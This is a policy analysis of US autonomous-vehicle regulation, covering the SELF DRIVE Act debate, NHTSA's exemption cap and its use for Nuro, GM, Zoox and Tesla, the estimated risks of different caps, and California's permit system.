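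Smith objected on different grounds. He argued that people are dying because Americans are careless about road safety in general, and that caution about automation has little to do with it. Per mile, driving in the United States is twice as dangerous as in Canada or Australia, and other rich countries cut their road deaths without driverless fleets over the same 15 years in which American deaths rose. The Center for Auto Safety's current director, Brooks (2026), told a House subcommittee that carmakers are still resisting rules on automatic emergency braking, speeding and drunk driving that could save lives now. The country could adopt those rules and driverless cars together, so these points don't undermine RAND's arithmetic, but they make it harder to present 40,000 deaths a year as a result of regulating automation.

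### Keep the cap low and the states free

In a January 2026 letter, *Disregard for consumer safety, state and local law, and civil justice* (Schmidtke, Brooks, Doroshow and colleagues, 2026), Michael Brooks and 13 other signatories argued against the SELF DRIVE Act. They came from groups that include Public Citizen, Consumer Watchdog and the League of American Bicyclists. They wrote that the federal government ordinarily writes a safety rule before it stops states from contradicting it, whereas the bill would have stopped the states while no federal rule for automated driving existed. In exchange, companies would have had to produce a safety case, which the signatories compared to a quiz that manufacturers "write themselves, grade themselves, and never have to turn in".

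The letter was about a January draft. Latta's February bill addressed part of the complaint by letting NHTSA demand the safety case, but the agency would still not have to approve the safety case before the cars went on sale.

Markey and Blumenthal made the same objection to the Senate bill in 2018. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Advocates Urges You to Oppose the AI Moratorium Language* extended it to a 2025 proposal in Congress to restrict state AI laws, arguing that those laws include protections against unsafe automated vehicles and that no federal minimum exists to replace them. The senior Democrats on the House committee focused more on the regulator. Schakowsky (2026), in her *Opening Statement as Prepared for Delivery*, said that innovation and safety had not been going together and that NHTSA needed the resources to do its job. Pallone (2026), in his *Opening Statement as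 Prepared for Delivery* at the same session, complained that the Trump administration had not implemented many of the safety provisions in the 2021 infrastructure law. If the agency is behind on rules Congress has already ordered, Democrats have some reason not to make it the only regulator.

The second argument is that pedestrians, unlike passengers, have not consented to the risk of a robotaxi. Brooks called those who might die "innocent victims" of an experiment for which they had not volunteered, and said that the courts were their last protection. Elaine Herzberg's death in 2018 is an example. She had no way of knowing that Uber had set up its software so that it would sometimes not brake, or that the test driver had television playing on her phone, as federal investigators found, according to Streetsblog USA.

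The critics want someone to answer for the risk. Nobody consents to drunk drivers either, and human drivers killed most of the roughly 7,100 pedestrians who died in 2024, but police can ticket a human driver, a state can suspend the license, and a court can hold the driver liable. The January draft defined the automated system as the driver. Schmidtke and colleagues objected that a state cannot ticket software or suspend its license, and they wanted the law to name the manufacturer as the driver. Smith, who did not share their hostility to the industry, also told senators that these vehicles have drivers and that the drivers are the companies.

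Lawsuits matter to the critics for the same reason, so they asked Congress to ban forced arbitration. Arbitrators don't have to follow the rules of evidence, the proceedings are private, and appeals seldom succeed. The critics cited a 2002 law as precedent. It barred car manufacturers from forcing arbitration on their own dealers, and the critics thought passengers deserved the same protection.

Trial lawyers, who earn fees from such cases, have pressed this point since the 2017 bills. In the opinion piece *Why are trial lawyers blocking robot cars?*, Carney (2026) calls them the biggest obstacle to safer cars and says that they profit when people get hurt. The lawyers do have a financial interest, but so do the companies, because arbitration keeps claims against them private. Neither interest settles whether an injured passenger should be able to go to court.

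The critics' third argument concerns data. Schmidtke and colleagues said the draft would stop states from requiring video even of serious crashes. Brooks added that the draft asked for less crash reporting than NHTSA already requires, and for nothing on near misses or on disengagements, when the system hands over or gives up control. He also complained that companies black out parts of their existing reports without showing that the material is confidential. Consumer Reports wants a national database that covers hard braking, evasive steering and other warning signs, with secrecy only for true trade secrets. Farrah also wants a national database, but with strict protection for business information. His would include only crashes above a minimum level of damage, so it would not record a car that brakes at the last moment and misses a cyclist.

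The Teamsters are not the only workers' group with reasons to resist. In February 2026 the transport unions of the AFL-CIO, the main American labor federation, submitted a statement to the Senate hearing (Regan (2026), in *Statement for the Record*), and Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026) described the industry as pushing Latta's bill "against union resistance". Independent truckers, who are small business owners, also opposed the bill. OOIDA's *Opposition to H.R. 7390, SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (2026) objects on grounds of safety and a lack of openness about how driverless trucks perform, though OOIDA's members also stand to lose work. Farrah replied to the jobs argument with a study funded by the Transportation Department that estimated automated trucking would add up to 35,000 jobs a year across the economy.

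Brooks objected that a cap of 90,000 exemptions per manufacturer would put many more vehicles on the road that cannot meet federal standards. He also objected to approving late applications automatically, whether or not the company had shown that its cars were as safe as compliant ones. Consumer Reports wanted companies to use exemptions only for equipment that automation fully replaces, such as a brake pedal, and only after a public process that weighs the evidence. It did not defend the 2,500 cap, and its limit on what an exemption can cover would work much the same at any cap.

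Local officials have a practical stake in the question. Smith told senators that cities share maps of schools and warnings about special events with the companies, and that their emergency crews wake sleeping passengers and move stuck cars. These officials want to know how to punish a moving violation and what a fleet will do if a disaster cuts off its remote staff. The public seems to side with them. In a national Consumer Reports survey in December 2024, 52 percent of adults thought local government should keep the power to decide whether and how the cars run, and 21 percent thought it should not.

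People may become more accepting of driverless cars after riding in one. Farrah cited a J.D. Power survey in which 77 percent of people who had ridden in a robotaxi were comfortable with public road tests, against 35 percent of non-riders in the same cities. But people choose whether to ride, so many of the riders probably liked the idea beforehand.

### Permission that widens with the evidence

Tests cannot establish in advance how safe a driverless car will be, so some of the evidence has to come from public roads, where mistakes can hurt people. Supporters of staged release want a regulator to allow only as much driving as the evidence so far justifies.

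In the earlier example, officials cannot tell whether a fleet will have one injury crash per million miles or five. If they allow 100 million miles at once, they can expect 100 crashes in the good case and 500 in the bad one. If they allow 5 million miles first, they can expect 5 crashes or 25, which are easy to tell apart. They can then stop the bad fleet after about 25 crashes, or let the good one expand. Starting small delays the good fleet, and by RAND's reasoning that delay also leads to deaths, though far fewer over a few months than over 20 years.

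Smith came closest to this position at the Senate hearing. He called safety "a marriage, not a wedding", meaning that no single test, certificate or approval can establish it. In his view, a safety case should be a document that outsiders question and the company keeps updating. In 2024 the federal advisory committee he vice-chaired recommended that the Transportation Department set clear goals and move towards them iteratively, because both the technology and its regulation were uncertain. However, Smith did not propose a ladder of permits. He would instead judge whether a company is trustworthy by whether it explains its reasoning, admits failures and repairs the harm. He also opposes preemption, partly because states can order unsafe cars and drivers off the road.

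Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, has worked on the engineering side of the same idea. He was a main author of UL 4600, a 2020 standard for safety cases under which a company keeps checking its claims against road data after its cars enter service.

Smith and Kalra also give a political reason for going gradually. Kalra feared that one bad crash could turn the public against the whole industry. Smith compared local power over the cars to a release valve on a boiler, because communities that can say no are less likely to explode. He would advise any town against a ban, but he wants towns to have the option because it lets him discuss the question with them. A weakness in his argument is that a wave of local bans could be the backlash that Kalra feared.

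Waymo already uses a staged process internally. Peña testified that the company judges whether a particular version of the system is ready for a particular area and scale of mileage. A committee of senior staff receives a report based on twelve sets of tests and analyses, then makes a recommendation to a safety board. Waymo does not issue a software update, enlarge its fleet or extend its territory without this review. The board's three members are the chief safety officer, the chief product officer and a co-chief executive, so people with a stake in growth make the final decision. The testing firm TÜV SÜD audited the company's safety case programme and found that it followed industry standards, but this finding does not cover how often the cars crash.

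Supporters of staged permission would, in effect, give an outside body a vote on that board. NHTSA's adjustable permissions for exempted cars are the closest equivalent in federal law. Farrah's association asked Congress for a national demonstration programme that would give NHTSA more data, but wanted it to be voluntary, which would let a company that disliked the terms stay out.

Staged permission creates problems for both the companies and the regulator. Peña told senators that certainty brings investment, and a company planning a factory for cars without steering wheels would lack that certainty if its next 10,000 sales depended on how an official interpreted last year's crashes. Companies would also have more reason to classify a crash as minor, because their permission to expand would depend on their own reports. The regulator would need staff who could assess those reports. Smith described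 NHTSA and its trucking counterpart as "tiny agencies" with impossible mandates, which would need specialists and skilled hackers to supervise automated driving properly. An agency without such people would probably either approve every step or let applications pile up.

### Where they disagree about the facts

Brooks is right to fear a 36-fold increase in the exemption cap if the cap limits risk in practice. But a car that keeps its manual controls needs no exemption, and the companies did not ask for a higher cap in February, which suggests that the cap was not their main obstacle. Counting how many of the driverless cars on the road ever needed an exemption would help show how much the cap limits risk.

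Smith and the consumer groups think that state permits can stop a dangerous operator when the federal government is slow. Senator Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, blames conflicting state rules for slowing adoption (Senate Commerce Committee, *Chairman Cruz*). Both could be right, since a permit requirement that can stop a dangerous operator can also delay a safe one. Smith's remark about California and Texas also suggests that a strict state may only send the cars to a lenient one. Stopping an operator in one state reduces national risk if the operator improves or gives up, but does much less if it moves to another state.

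Nobody in the debate opposes crash reports outright. Brooks called NHTSA's reporting order a "powerful tool" for enforcement and wants Congress to write it into law so that no administration can revoke it. Farrah used data from the order as evidence that the cars are safe, and Duffy's department kept the order but cut requirements it considered unnecessary. They disagree about how much data to collect. More reporting would help if NHTSA acts on what it receives or if companies drive more carefully because the public can see the results. Otherwise, near-miss data would mostly add paperwork.

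The largest disagreement is over whether the cars are already safer than human drivers. Peña told senators that Waymo's cars have about a tenth as many crashes causing serious injury as human drivers over the same distance in the same places. *Waymo to defend self-driving safety record, warn on China* (Shepardson, 2026) noted that federal agencies were then investigating a Waymo car that had struck a child near a school and others that had driven past stopped school buses. A fleet with a low crash rate can still have a dangerous fault. Moravy cited a sevenfold improvement for Tesla, but his figure came from a driver assistance system with a person watching the road, so it is weak evidence about the same car with nobody at the wheel.

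Consumer Reports warned Congress against assuming that "all AVs are safer than human drivers". If every company's cars were as safe as Waymo says its own are, the case for a low cap would be weak and RAND's arithmetic would favor a quick release. But if only one company's cars are that safe, a law that let every manufacturer with a finished safety case onto the road would also let in less safe cars.

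## The exemption cap: whom it bound and whom it missed

Most driverless cars on American roads have never come under the exemption cap. Waymo runs thousands of them without an exemption because it kept the steering wheels and pedals. Zoox, the first robotaxi company with an exemption for commercial service, had 105 cars when NHTSA granted the exemption in July 2026, about 4 percent of the 2,500 it may now deploy each year. Tesla has built a car without permanent controls and declared that it needs no exemption.

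### How a company gets an exemption

The Safety Act forbids a manufacturer to sell or commercially deploy a vehicle that fails any federal standard that applies to it. Section 30113 lets NHTSA suspend some of the standards for a limited time, and the agency calls the result a general exemption. A company can apply on any of four grounds, which NHTSA set out in its July 2026 notice on exemptions:

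- Complying would cause substantial economic hardship to a manufacturer that has tried in good faith to comply.
- The exemption would make it easier to develop or field-test a new safety feature that is at least as safe as the standard.
- The exemption would make it easier to develop or field-test a low-emission vehicle, without unreasonably lowering its safety.
- Complying would prevent the company from selling a vehicle that is at least as safe overall as one that meets the standards.

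Developers of driverless vehicles have typically relied on the grounds other than hardship. Those grounds carry the 2,500 limit and the two-year term.

The company has to explain which requirements its vehicle fails and why an exemption would serve the public interest. NHTSA can ask for more information. It then publishes a notice, takes public comments and publishes a decision. Zoox applied on August 22, 2025, and answered a round of questions in January 2026. NHTSA opened a 30-day comment period in March and received 120 comments, according to the Federal Register's *Zoox-Receipt of Application for Temporary Exemption*. NHTSA granted the exemption 11 months after Zoox applied.

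To grant an exemption, NHTSA must find that at least one of the grounds applies and that the exemption is consistent with the public interest and the Safety Act. The public interest finding gives officials broad discretion. In *Nuro, Inc.; Grant of Temporary Exemption for a Low-Speed Vehicle* (2020), NHTSA listed technological innovation, economic effects and the environment among the factors it may consider. The agency can attach any terms it considers appropriate and end the exemption if the company breaks them.

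In its safety finding for Nuro's delivery vehicle, NHTSA compared the exempted version with a hypothetical one that was identical except that it met the standards. Both would have run the same software, so the comparison did not test the software's quality, and NHTSA acknowledged that the system's driving ability "was not a factor" in its findings. An exemption granted on this reasoning shows that a car is no more dangerous for lacking a mirror, but not that it can drive. NHTSA left open whether it would reason the same way about a vehicle that needed relief from many more requirements.

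The cap also limits how many vehicles a company can add each year, but not the total size of its fleet. A company that adds the maximum for two years has 5,000 vehicles. Those vehicles can stay on the road after the exemption ends, so NHTSA wrote Nuro's terms to last for their useful life.

### Testing without a general exemption

Two other provisions, both meant for testing and similar purposes, let companies run non-compliant vehicles on public roads. The limit of 2,500 applies to neither.

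Section 30114(a) allows special exemptions for research, investigations, demonstrations, training, racing, show and display. Until April 2025, NHTSA granted these only for imported vehicles, which put companies that built their prototypes in the United States at a disadvantage. Between 2016 and 2025 it issued special exemptions for more than 460 imported vehicles with automated driving systems, spread over some 360 projects in 31 states, an average of about 1.3 vehicles per project. NHTSA sets the number of vehicles and the terms of use in each exemption letter, and it has not let companies use the vehicles for a paid service, as they can under a general exemption.

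The other provision, section 30112(b)(10), dates from December 2015. It lets a manufacturer test non-compliant vehicles on public roads without applying, as long as it agrees not to sell them afterwards. It covers only companies that had made and distributed compliant vehicles in the United States before the law passed, so General Motors qualifies but a start-up whose first product is a driverless car does not.

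In 2021 a lawyer for a qualifying manufacturer asked NHTSA whether the company's test cars could later carry paying passengers if the agency exempted identical new ones. In May 2022 NHTSA agreed that this would be logical but said its regulation limited exemptions to vehicles built after the exemption was granted. It had clarified that rule in 1974 to stop companies from building illegal cars and having them excused afterward. In July 2026 NHTSA issued an interim rule that gives its administrator discretion to exempt vehicles already built, according to its *Trump's Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation*. The change spares companies from scrapping good test cars, but it also undermines the purpose of the 1974 clarification.

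### Nuro's small exception

Nuro's R2X was about as easy a case as NHTSA could have had. It was an electric delivery vehicle with a top speed of 25 miles per hour that carried groceries and no people. Vehicles that slow have to meet only one federal standard, so Nuro needed relief from just three requirements, on mirrors, windshield glass and how long a backup camera's picture stays on. All three protect or inform a person inside the vehicle. Nuro applied in October 2018, and NHTSA did not grant the exemption until February 2020.

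Nuro wanted to report only a small subset of crashes, and a carmakers' group argued that NHTSA should not ask for data on the driving system. NHTSA rejected both positions. It required Nuro to give notice of any crash within 24 hours and, if the system had been driving, a detailed account of what the sensors had detected in the 30 seconds before. Every 90 days, Nuro also had to report its mileage, software changes and any traffic violations. NHTSA did not issue its general crash reporting order until 2021, so for more than a year the exemption gave it information that it could not routinely get from other driverless fleets.

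The exemption allowed Nuro to build up to 5,000 vehicles, but the number it built does not appear to be public. By April 2026, Nuro was applying to California to add the Lucid Gravity, an ordinary production SUV with a steering wheel, to a pilot programme that uses human drivers, according to its letter to the state's utilities commission (Nuro, 2026).

### GM's unanswered petitions

General Motors asked NHTSA for an exemption in January 2018, for a version of the Chevrolet Bolt without a steering wheel or pedals. NHTSA took 15 months to ask for public comment on the petition, and GM later decided to withdraw it (Reuters, 2020). By then GM's robotaxi unit, Cruise, had designed the Origin, a shuttle with facing seats and sliding doors. In 2022 GM petitioned for permission to deploy up to 2,500 Origins a year, the legal maximum.

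NHTSA had still not decided on GM's petition in July 2024, when GM put the Origin on indefinite hold and moved Cruise's development to the next Bolt (Carrier Management (2024)). GM said a regular production car would cost less and avoid the regulatory problems of approving a vehicle like the Origin, according to Motor Authority. Cruise was also in trouble after a serious crash in 2023, so the exemption was probably not GM's only reason. Ford had also filed a petition, and EVMagz reported that both companies eventually withdrew theirs after long delays.

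GM petitioned for an exemption twice in six and a half years and never got a decision. The delay did more to stop the Origin than the limit of 2,500 did. Meanwhile, Cruise built up a fleet of Bolts that kept their manual controls. It is hard to say how many cars the failed petitions kept off the road, because GM might have built exempted vehicles in addition to the Bolts or instead of them.

The City and County of San Francisco (2023) told NHTSA that it knew of no state or federal agency collecting data on the new hazards of driverless operation, such as cars that obstruct the street. The city asked NHTSA to make reporting of these hazards a condition of any approval for the Origin.

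### Zoox changes course

Zoox announced in July 2022 that its robotaxi met every federal standard, although the vehicle has no steering wheel or pedals and drives equally well in both directions. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), which closed the agency's file on the matter, described the company as "an outlier in the industry" for self-certifying the car instead of asking for an exemption.

The dispute that followed lasted three years. NHTSA ordered Zoox to explain its certification in September 2022 and opened a formal audit in March 2023. It inspected two of the vehicles and, in December 2024, sent Zoox a report listing several apparent violations. In June 2025 Zoox applied for a special exemption to demonstrate the cars. NHTSA granted it that August for 64 vehicles, minus some older ones that Zoox had taken off public roads, and closed the audit without a penalty. Zoox had to cover or remove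 every statement on the cars that they met all the standards.

The August 2025 letter from NHTSA (2025) is the most detailed example of federal staged release so far. It barred Zoox from charging fares and limited it to 50 cars at a time until it had reported on a full month of driving, supplied performance metrics and met with NHTSA for feedback. The cars could go no faster than 25 miles per hour in San Francisco and 45 around Las Vegas, and they had to stay off the road in heavy rain or in winds above 25 miles per hour. A trained remote assistant had to be on duty whenever the cars ran. Zoox had to ask before changing almost anything and allow NHTSA at least 45 days to respond.

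Zoox had to report much more than crashes. It had to tell NHTSA about any car that was stuck in a traffic lane for more than two minutes, which is close to what San Francisco had asked for two years earlier. Each month it also had to list each car's mileage and every unplanned disengagement, lost connection longer than 15 seconds and instance of very hard braking. NHTSA could change or revoke the permission at its discretion.

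Zoox applied for the commercial exemption 18 days after it received this letter. On July 30, 2026, NHTSA announced that it had granted the exemption on the ground that the car is at least as safe overall as a compliant one. The exemption runs until July 31, 2028 and covers parts of eight standards: windshield defrosting, wipers, lighting, rear visibility, brakes, glass and two on protecting occupants in a crash (NHTSA (2026)). Zoox may not sell the cars to the public, must keep its remote operators in the United States and must publish maps of where the cars run. "We have the ability to pull the exemption if we see major safety issues," NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, told Reuters in an interview carried by Carrier Management. Earlier in July, Zoox had recalled all 105 of its vehicles because the software might not detect heavy smoke.

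Zoox still needed state and local approval before it could charge for rides (Funk and O'Neil, 2026). It planned to start taking fares in Las Vegas in September. More than 500,000 people had ridden in its cars since the service began, according to Autonomous Vehicle International. Waymo provides about that many trips in little more than a week.

### Tesla takes the route Zoox gave up

Tesla opened a commercial service with a small number of Cybercabs in Austin on September 3, 2026, and told NHTSA that it had certified them as meeting every standard. NHTSA opened an audit the same day. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) lists an estimated 1,000 Cybercabs and describes them as lacking "permanently attached" conventional controls. The auditors want to know, among other things, how far Tesla relied on a judgment that some standards do not apply to the car.

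A manufacturer can sometimes legitimately decide that a requirement doesn't apply to its vehicle because the vehicle lacks the feature the requirement refers to. When Nuro left seat belts out of the R2X, the association of state motor vehicle administrators objected that companies would start choosing which rules applied to them. NHTSA replied that the rule requires a belt at each seating position, and the R2X had no seats.

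The brake standard is a harder case because it requires that the service brakes "shall be activated by means of a foot control", with no exception for a car without pedals. Zoox conceded in its application that it needed relief from this standard. CarScoops' *NHTSA Wants Tesla To Explain What Made Cybercab Street Legal* (2026) describes the 21 requests that NHTSA sent Tesla on September 10. NHTSA asked how the Cybercab meets the brake rule and whether Tesla certified the car with temporary controls attached. If it did, NHTSA wanted to know how removing them complies with the federal ban on disabling required safety equipment. It also demanded any evidence that the cars do not comply, including results that Tesla considered invalid.

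Tesla asked for eight more weeks and got until October 30. It answered, but *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the public version of its response is one sentence, in which Tesla states that the entire file is confidential business information. Outsiders therefore cannot judge Tesla's legal argument. By late October, NHTSA had announced no finding of a violation. *U.S. Safety Agency Sets Oct. 30 Deadline for Tesla Cybercab Answers* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported at that time that Tesla hoped to deliver the first Cybercabs to private customers by the end of the year.

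The Zoox audit took 21 months to produce an inspection report. At that pace, a report on the Cybercab would arrive in June 2028. Tesla may be counting on the delay, because NHTSA is rewriting the rules in question and may finish first. Axios' *Tesla's Cybercab triggers regulatory game of chicken* interprets the company's strategy this way and adds that Elon Musk's plans depend on building Cybercabs by the millions, which no exemption would allow. If NHTSA does rule against Tesla, the July 2026 interim rule might let the agency exempt the estimated 1,000 cars already built, which would fit under the cap.

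| Vehicle | Manual controls | Route | Result | Fleet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuro R2X | None | General exemption, 2020 | Up to 5,000 over two years | Unclear |
| Cruise Origin | None | Petition, 2022 | No decision; GM shelved it | No commercial service |
| Waymo's cars | Kept | Self-certification | No exemption needed | Thousands |
| Zoox robotaxi | None | Self-certification in 2022, then exemptions in 2025 and 2026 | Up to 2,500 a year until July 2028 | 105 in July 2026 |
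| Tesla Cybercab | None permanently attached | Self-certification, 2026 | Under audit | About 1,000 |

### What the cap could save

If the cap did bind a company, its value would depend on how dangerous the cars were. Suppose a busy robotaxi covers 50,000 miles a year. One year's allowance of 2,500 cars would drive 125 million miles a year, and the 90,000 cars in the dropped House bill would drive 4.5 billion. In 2024 about 1.2 people died on American roads for every 100 million miles driven. The table shows the expected deaths at that rate, at five times that rate and at a tenth of it.

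| | 2,500 cars | 90,000 cars |
|---|---|---|
| Miles a year | 125 million | 4.5 billion |
| Deaths a year, if the cars match human drivers | 1.5 | 54 |
| Deaths a year, if they are five times worse | 7.5 | 270 |
| Deaths a year, if they are ten times better | 0.15 | 5.4 |

The national rate includes rural highways and motorcycles, so it is a rough guide for city taxis. The 54 deaths would also not be additional if these rides replaced trips with human drivers, because cars that only match human drivers would leave total deaths about the same, whatever the cap.

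The cap matters when the cars drive much worse or much better than people. In the worse case, 90,000 cars would kill 216 more people a year than human drivers would over the same distance, and 2,500 cars would kill 6 more, so the lower cap prevents 210 deaths. In the better case, the larger fleet would save about 49 lives and the smaller one about 1, so the lower cap means about 47 fewer lives saved. If these were the only two possibilities, the lower cap would be worth having whenever the chance of the worse case was above about 18 percent. Reasonable people could disagree about whether an unproven car exceeds that threshold.

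The calculation somewhat overstates the case for the low cap, because it assumes that nobody intervenes. A regulator that noticed a fleet killing people at five times the human rate would presumably stop it long before the 270th death. The calculation also leaves out growth over time. A company that used the full House allowance for five years would have 450,000 cars driving 22.5 billion miles a year, with 270 deaths a year at the human rate. Under the present cap, it could have 5,000 cars after two years, with 3 deaths a year at the same rate.

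Zoox's 105 cars would drive about 5 million miles a year. If they drove as well as people do, one death would be expected about every 16 years. Lowering the exemption cap to 1,000 cars or raising it to 90,000 would not change that figure, because Zoox's fleet is smaller than either cap. NHTSA's limit of 50 cars in operation at once, which applied in the first stage of the 2025 demonstration, was low enough to constrain Zoox.

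### What is replacing a flat number

NHTSA has been moving towards controls that fit each company. It used to attach terms to general exemptions only rarely, and when it did, a single set of terms lasted for the life of the vehicles. NHTSA concluded that this was impractical for software that keeps changing, because officials had to foresee at the start everything a fleet might later do. Working out such terms was one reason applications took so long.

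Under the new approach, the decision notice has one permanent condition: the company must follow whatever operational authorization is in force. NHTSA issues the first authorization on the same day as the exemption, based on what the system can do then, and the company can start at once. The company can later ask for more territory or other conditions. NHTSA changes the terms by a letter, which it has promised to publish, without a new exemption decision. The public had 30 days to comment on Zoox's application but may not get to comment before NHTSA allows Zoox to expand.

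An operational authorization can limit risk more precisely than the cap if NHTSA judges the evidence well. Zoox is subject to both, but only the authorization is likely to affect it soon.

NHTSA's January 2025 proposal, known as AV STEP, would have extended some of this oversight beyond exempted vehicles. It described a voluntary national programme that would also have been open to companies like Waymo, whose cars met the standards. Applicants would have had to get an independent assessment of their safety processes and report regularly, and NHTSA would have set terms for their operations. NHTSA withdrew the proposal, so the agency's strongest powers to set conditions in advance apply only to cars that need an exemption.

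NHTSA is updating its vehicle standards, and once that is done, it wrote, "individual vehicle exemptions may no longer be necessary". By July 2026 it had proposed changes on gear displays, windshields, brakes and tire placards, and had announced that it would revise the standards on controls, lighting, mirrors, stability control, sun visors and warning labels. Its list includes all eight standards in Zoox's exemption except the one on glass. When the Cybercab audit began, the agency said that it expected to finish these updates "in the coming months" and that the existing standards would stay in force until then (NHTSA).

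Once the rewrites take effect, a company could certify a car without pedals and build as many as it liked. The cap would stay in the statute but would restrict little. Operational authorizations would also lose their purpose, because they depend on the exemption. NHTSA could still use recalls, investigations and crash reports, as it can with Waymo.

The planned standard for driving ability is supposed to fill this gap, but it will probably come later. NHTSA is paying $5 million for a three-year consortium to gather the data for it. The consortium would finish in mid-2029, some months after the end of the presidential term in which Morrison wants the rule done. Officials may be able to work from early results. Otherwise, cars without controls could go several years without needing an exemption or a driving test.

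### Did the cap limit risk or change the cars?

The cap seems to have influenced what companies built much more than how many driverless cars they put on the road. Waymo kept manual controls in its cars and grew its fleet to thousands. GM dropped the Origin for a regular car, partly to avoid the approval process. Nuro moved towards production SUVs. Yet bad driving software is as dangerous to pedestrians in a car with a steering wheel as in one without.

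The limit of 2,500 shaped these choices less than the requirement to ask for an exemption at all. GM waited years for an answer to a petition within the cap. The terms of an exemption were another deterrent. After the Nuro grant, Open Road Law Blog (2020) warned that a company with an ordinary car might not seek an exemption for a small change if it then had to accept new reporting duties. The cap itself may have affected Tesla most, since Tesla wants to build far more cars than it allows. So far it has given Tesla a reason to claim that it needs no exemption.

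The best defense of the cap is that the exemption system brought Zoox under close federal oversight that it did not volunteer for. Zoox's cars appeared to break existing standards, so NHTSA could inspect them and press the company to apply for an exemption. The exemption it received requires mileage reports and limits the cars' speed, and NHTSA can withdraw it. NHTSA has no comparable file on Waymo's compliant cars, although they drive far more. The exemption rules gave the agency a way to supervise how a car drives before it has written any driving standard.

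This is a good argument for requiring exemptions, but a weaker one for a limit of 2,500. NHTSA could have imposed the same conditions on Zoox if the statute had allowed 90,000 cars, because its power to set terms does not depend on the cap. The cap is still of some use as a safeguard, because it would stop a company from growing too fast if the agency were too lenient or short of staff. But it applies only to cars with unusual equipment, and unusual equipment is a poor guide to whether a car is dangerous.

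Counting all driverless cars and their miles, separating those with exemptions from those without, would test this judgment. If exempted cars account for a tiny share of the miles in every year, the cap cannot have limited risk much directly. Waymo's and Zoox's fleets already suggest this. The companies' production plans would show the cap's indirect effect. GM knows how many Origins it would have built with a quick approval, and whether they would have replaced Bolts or been built in addition to them.

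The rewritten standards will provide a further test of the cap's effect. If the cap was holding back the total number of driverless cars, the fleets of Zoox and Tesla should grow sharply once they no longer need exemptions, and faster than Waymo's. If it mostly affected design, companies will switch to cars without steering wheels while the total grows at about the pace it would have anyway. Tesla's size and ambitions will make the results harder to interpret. While Zoox still needs an exemption, NHTSA could make the test more useful by comparing crashes per mile in Zoox's fleet, under its operational authorizations, with those of compliant fleets in the same cities.

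## State permits: who could stop a fleet

A company that kept the steering wheels in its driverless cars did not need federal permission to operate them, so only state officials could refuse it in advance. California required companies to obtain a series of permits, while Arizona and Texas let them start with almost no paperwork. A new federal law could override much of the states' authority, but so far their rules have differed, and comparing them is the closest thing to an experiment on whether permits make driverless cars safer.

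### California's ladder

A 2012 California law required the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to write rules for automated vehicles. The DMV first allowed testing without a driver, and public use, in 2018, according to CalChamber's *State OKs Driverless Testing, Public Use Rules for Autonomous Vehicles* (2018).

A robotaxi company in California now needs four permits, three of them from the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). The first lets it test cars with a trained driver in the seat, who watches the road and can take over at once. The second allows testing with nobody in the driver's seat, and the third allows deployment, which means any use of the cars outside a testing programme. The fourth, from the California Public Utilities Commission, which also regulates ride-hailing companies, lets the company charge fares. Members of the public may ride in a test car, but only for free,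 under the DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*.

In California, a manufacturer must test its autonomous cars for 50,000 miles with a test driver and another 50,000 without one before it can apply to deploy them. For trucks and other heavy vehicles, the requirement is 500,000 miles at each stage, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026).

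California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires much more from a company applying to deploy its cars. The company must describe the roads, places and weather its cars can handle and certify that they cannot drive themselves outside those conditions. It must tell local authorities which public roads the cars will use and when service will begin. The cars need a recorder that saves sensor data from the 30 seconds before a collision. The company must also certify that the cars meet federal standards or show that NHTSA has exempted them. If the cars need no driver, the DMV must give the public 30 days' notice before it approves the application.

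The DMV must also be satisfied that the cars do not pose an "unreasonable risk", a term the rules leave undefined (Covington & Burling, *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment*, 2026). The test miles are too few to settle this. In the earlier example, a good fleet had one injury crash per million miles and a bad one had five. Over 100,000 miles, they would average 0.1 and 0.5 injury crashes, so the bad fleet would finish testing without one about six times in ten. The DMV therefore also asks for reports of more common events, such as hard braking and cars that stop and cannot move.

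A company that already has a deployment permit must apply again to make any of seven kinds of change, including entering new territory, using a different type of road, running at different hours, adding a new model of car and raising the top speed by more than 15 miles per hour. Each application requires another 25,000 test miles for an ordinary car. The list doesn't include software updates or larger fleets, so a company could go from 100 cars to 1,000 in the same area without applying again, although its safety case has to give some idea of the fleet it expects. The permit system is a form of staged release, but it controls where and how the cars drive much more than how many there are.

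### What changed in 2026

The rules took their current form on April 28, 2026. The largest addition is a compulsory safety case at every stage, covering software, cybersecurity, remote staff and the company's response to a crash. DMV staff will judge its substance and may bring in outside experts. The SELF DRIVE Act of 2026 would also have required a safety case, but NHTSA would not have had to approve it before the cars went on sale.

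Since July 1, a police officer who sees a driverless car break a traffic law can also send the manufacturer a notice, because there is no driver to ticket. The company has 72 hours to respond. Emergency officials can declare an area off limits, and a company must then direct its cars to leave within two minutes. Firefighters and police must be able to reach a person at the company within 30 seconds.

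The DMV also gained penalties short of suspension. It can order a company to run fewer cars, stay out of certain areas, avoid bad weather or put a person back in the car. It can suspend a permit at once for an imminent hazard or for misrepresenting safety information, and the suspension stays in force while the company waits for a hearing.

The rules also ended California's ban on driverless vehicles weighing more than 10,000 pounds. That opened the state to freight companies and angered the Teamsters, who sued the DMV in August (Chenoweth 2026, *Autonomous truck deployment prompts pushback as states write rules*).

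### Tempe, March 2018

California's permit system faced its first serious test in December 2016, when Uber began running modified Volvo SUVs in San Francisco without a permit. State law defined an autonomous vehicle as one that could drive without a person's active control or monitoring. Uber argued that its cars did not meet this definition because a person was always monitoring them. Twenty other companies had obtained the permit, and the state offered Uber the same terms, according to The Drive's *Arizona Opens Arms to Uber*. Uber refused. The DMV revoked the cars' registrations, and Uber hauled them to Arizona (Fortune, 2016).

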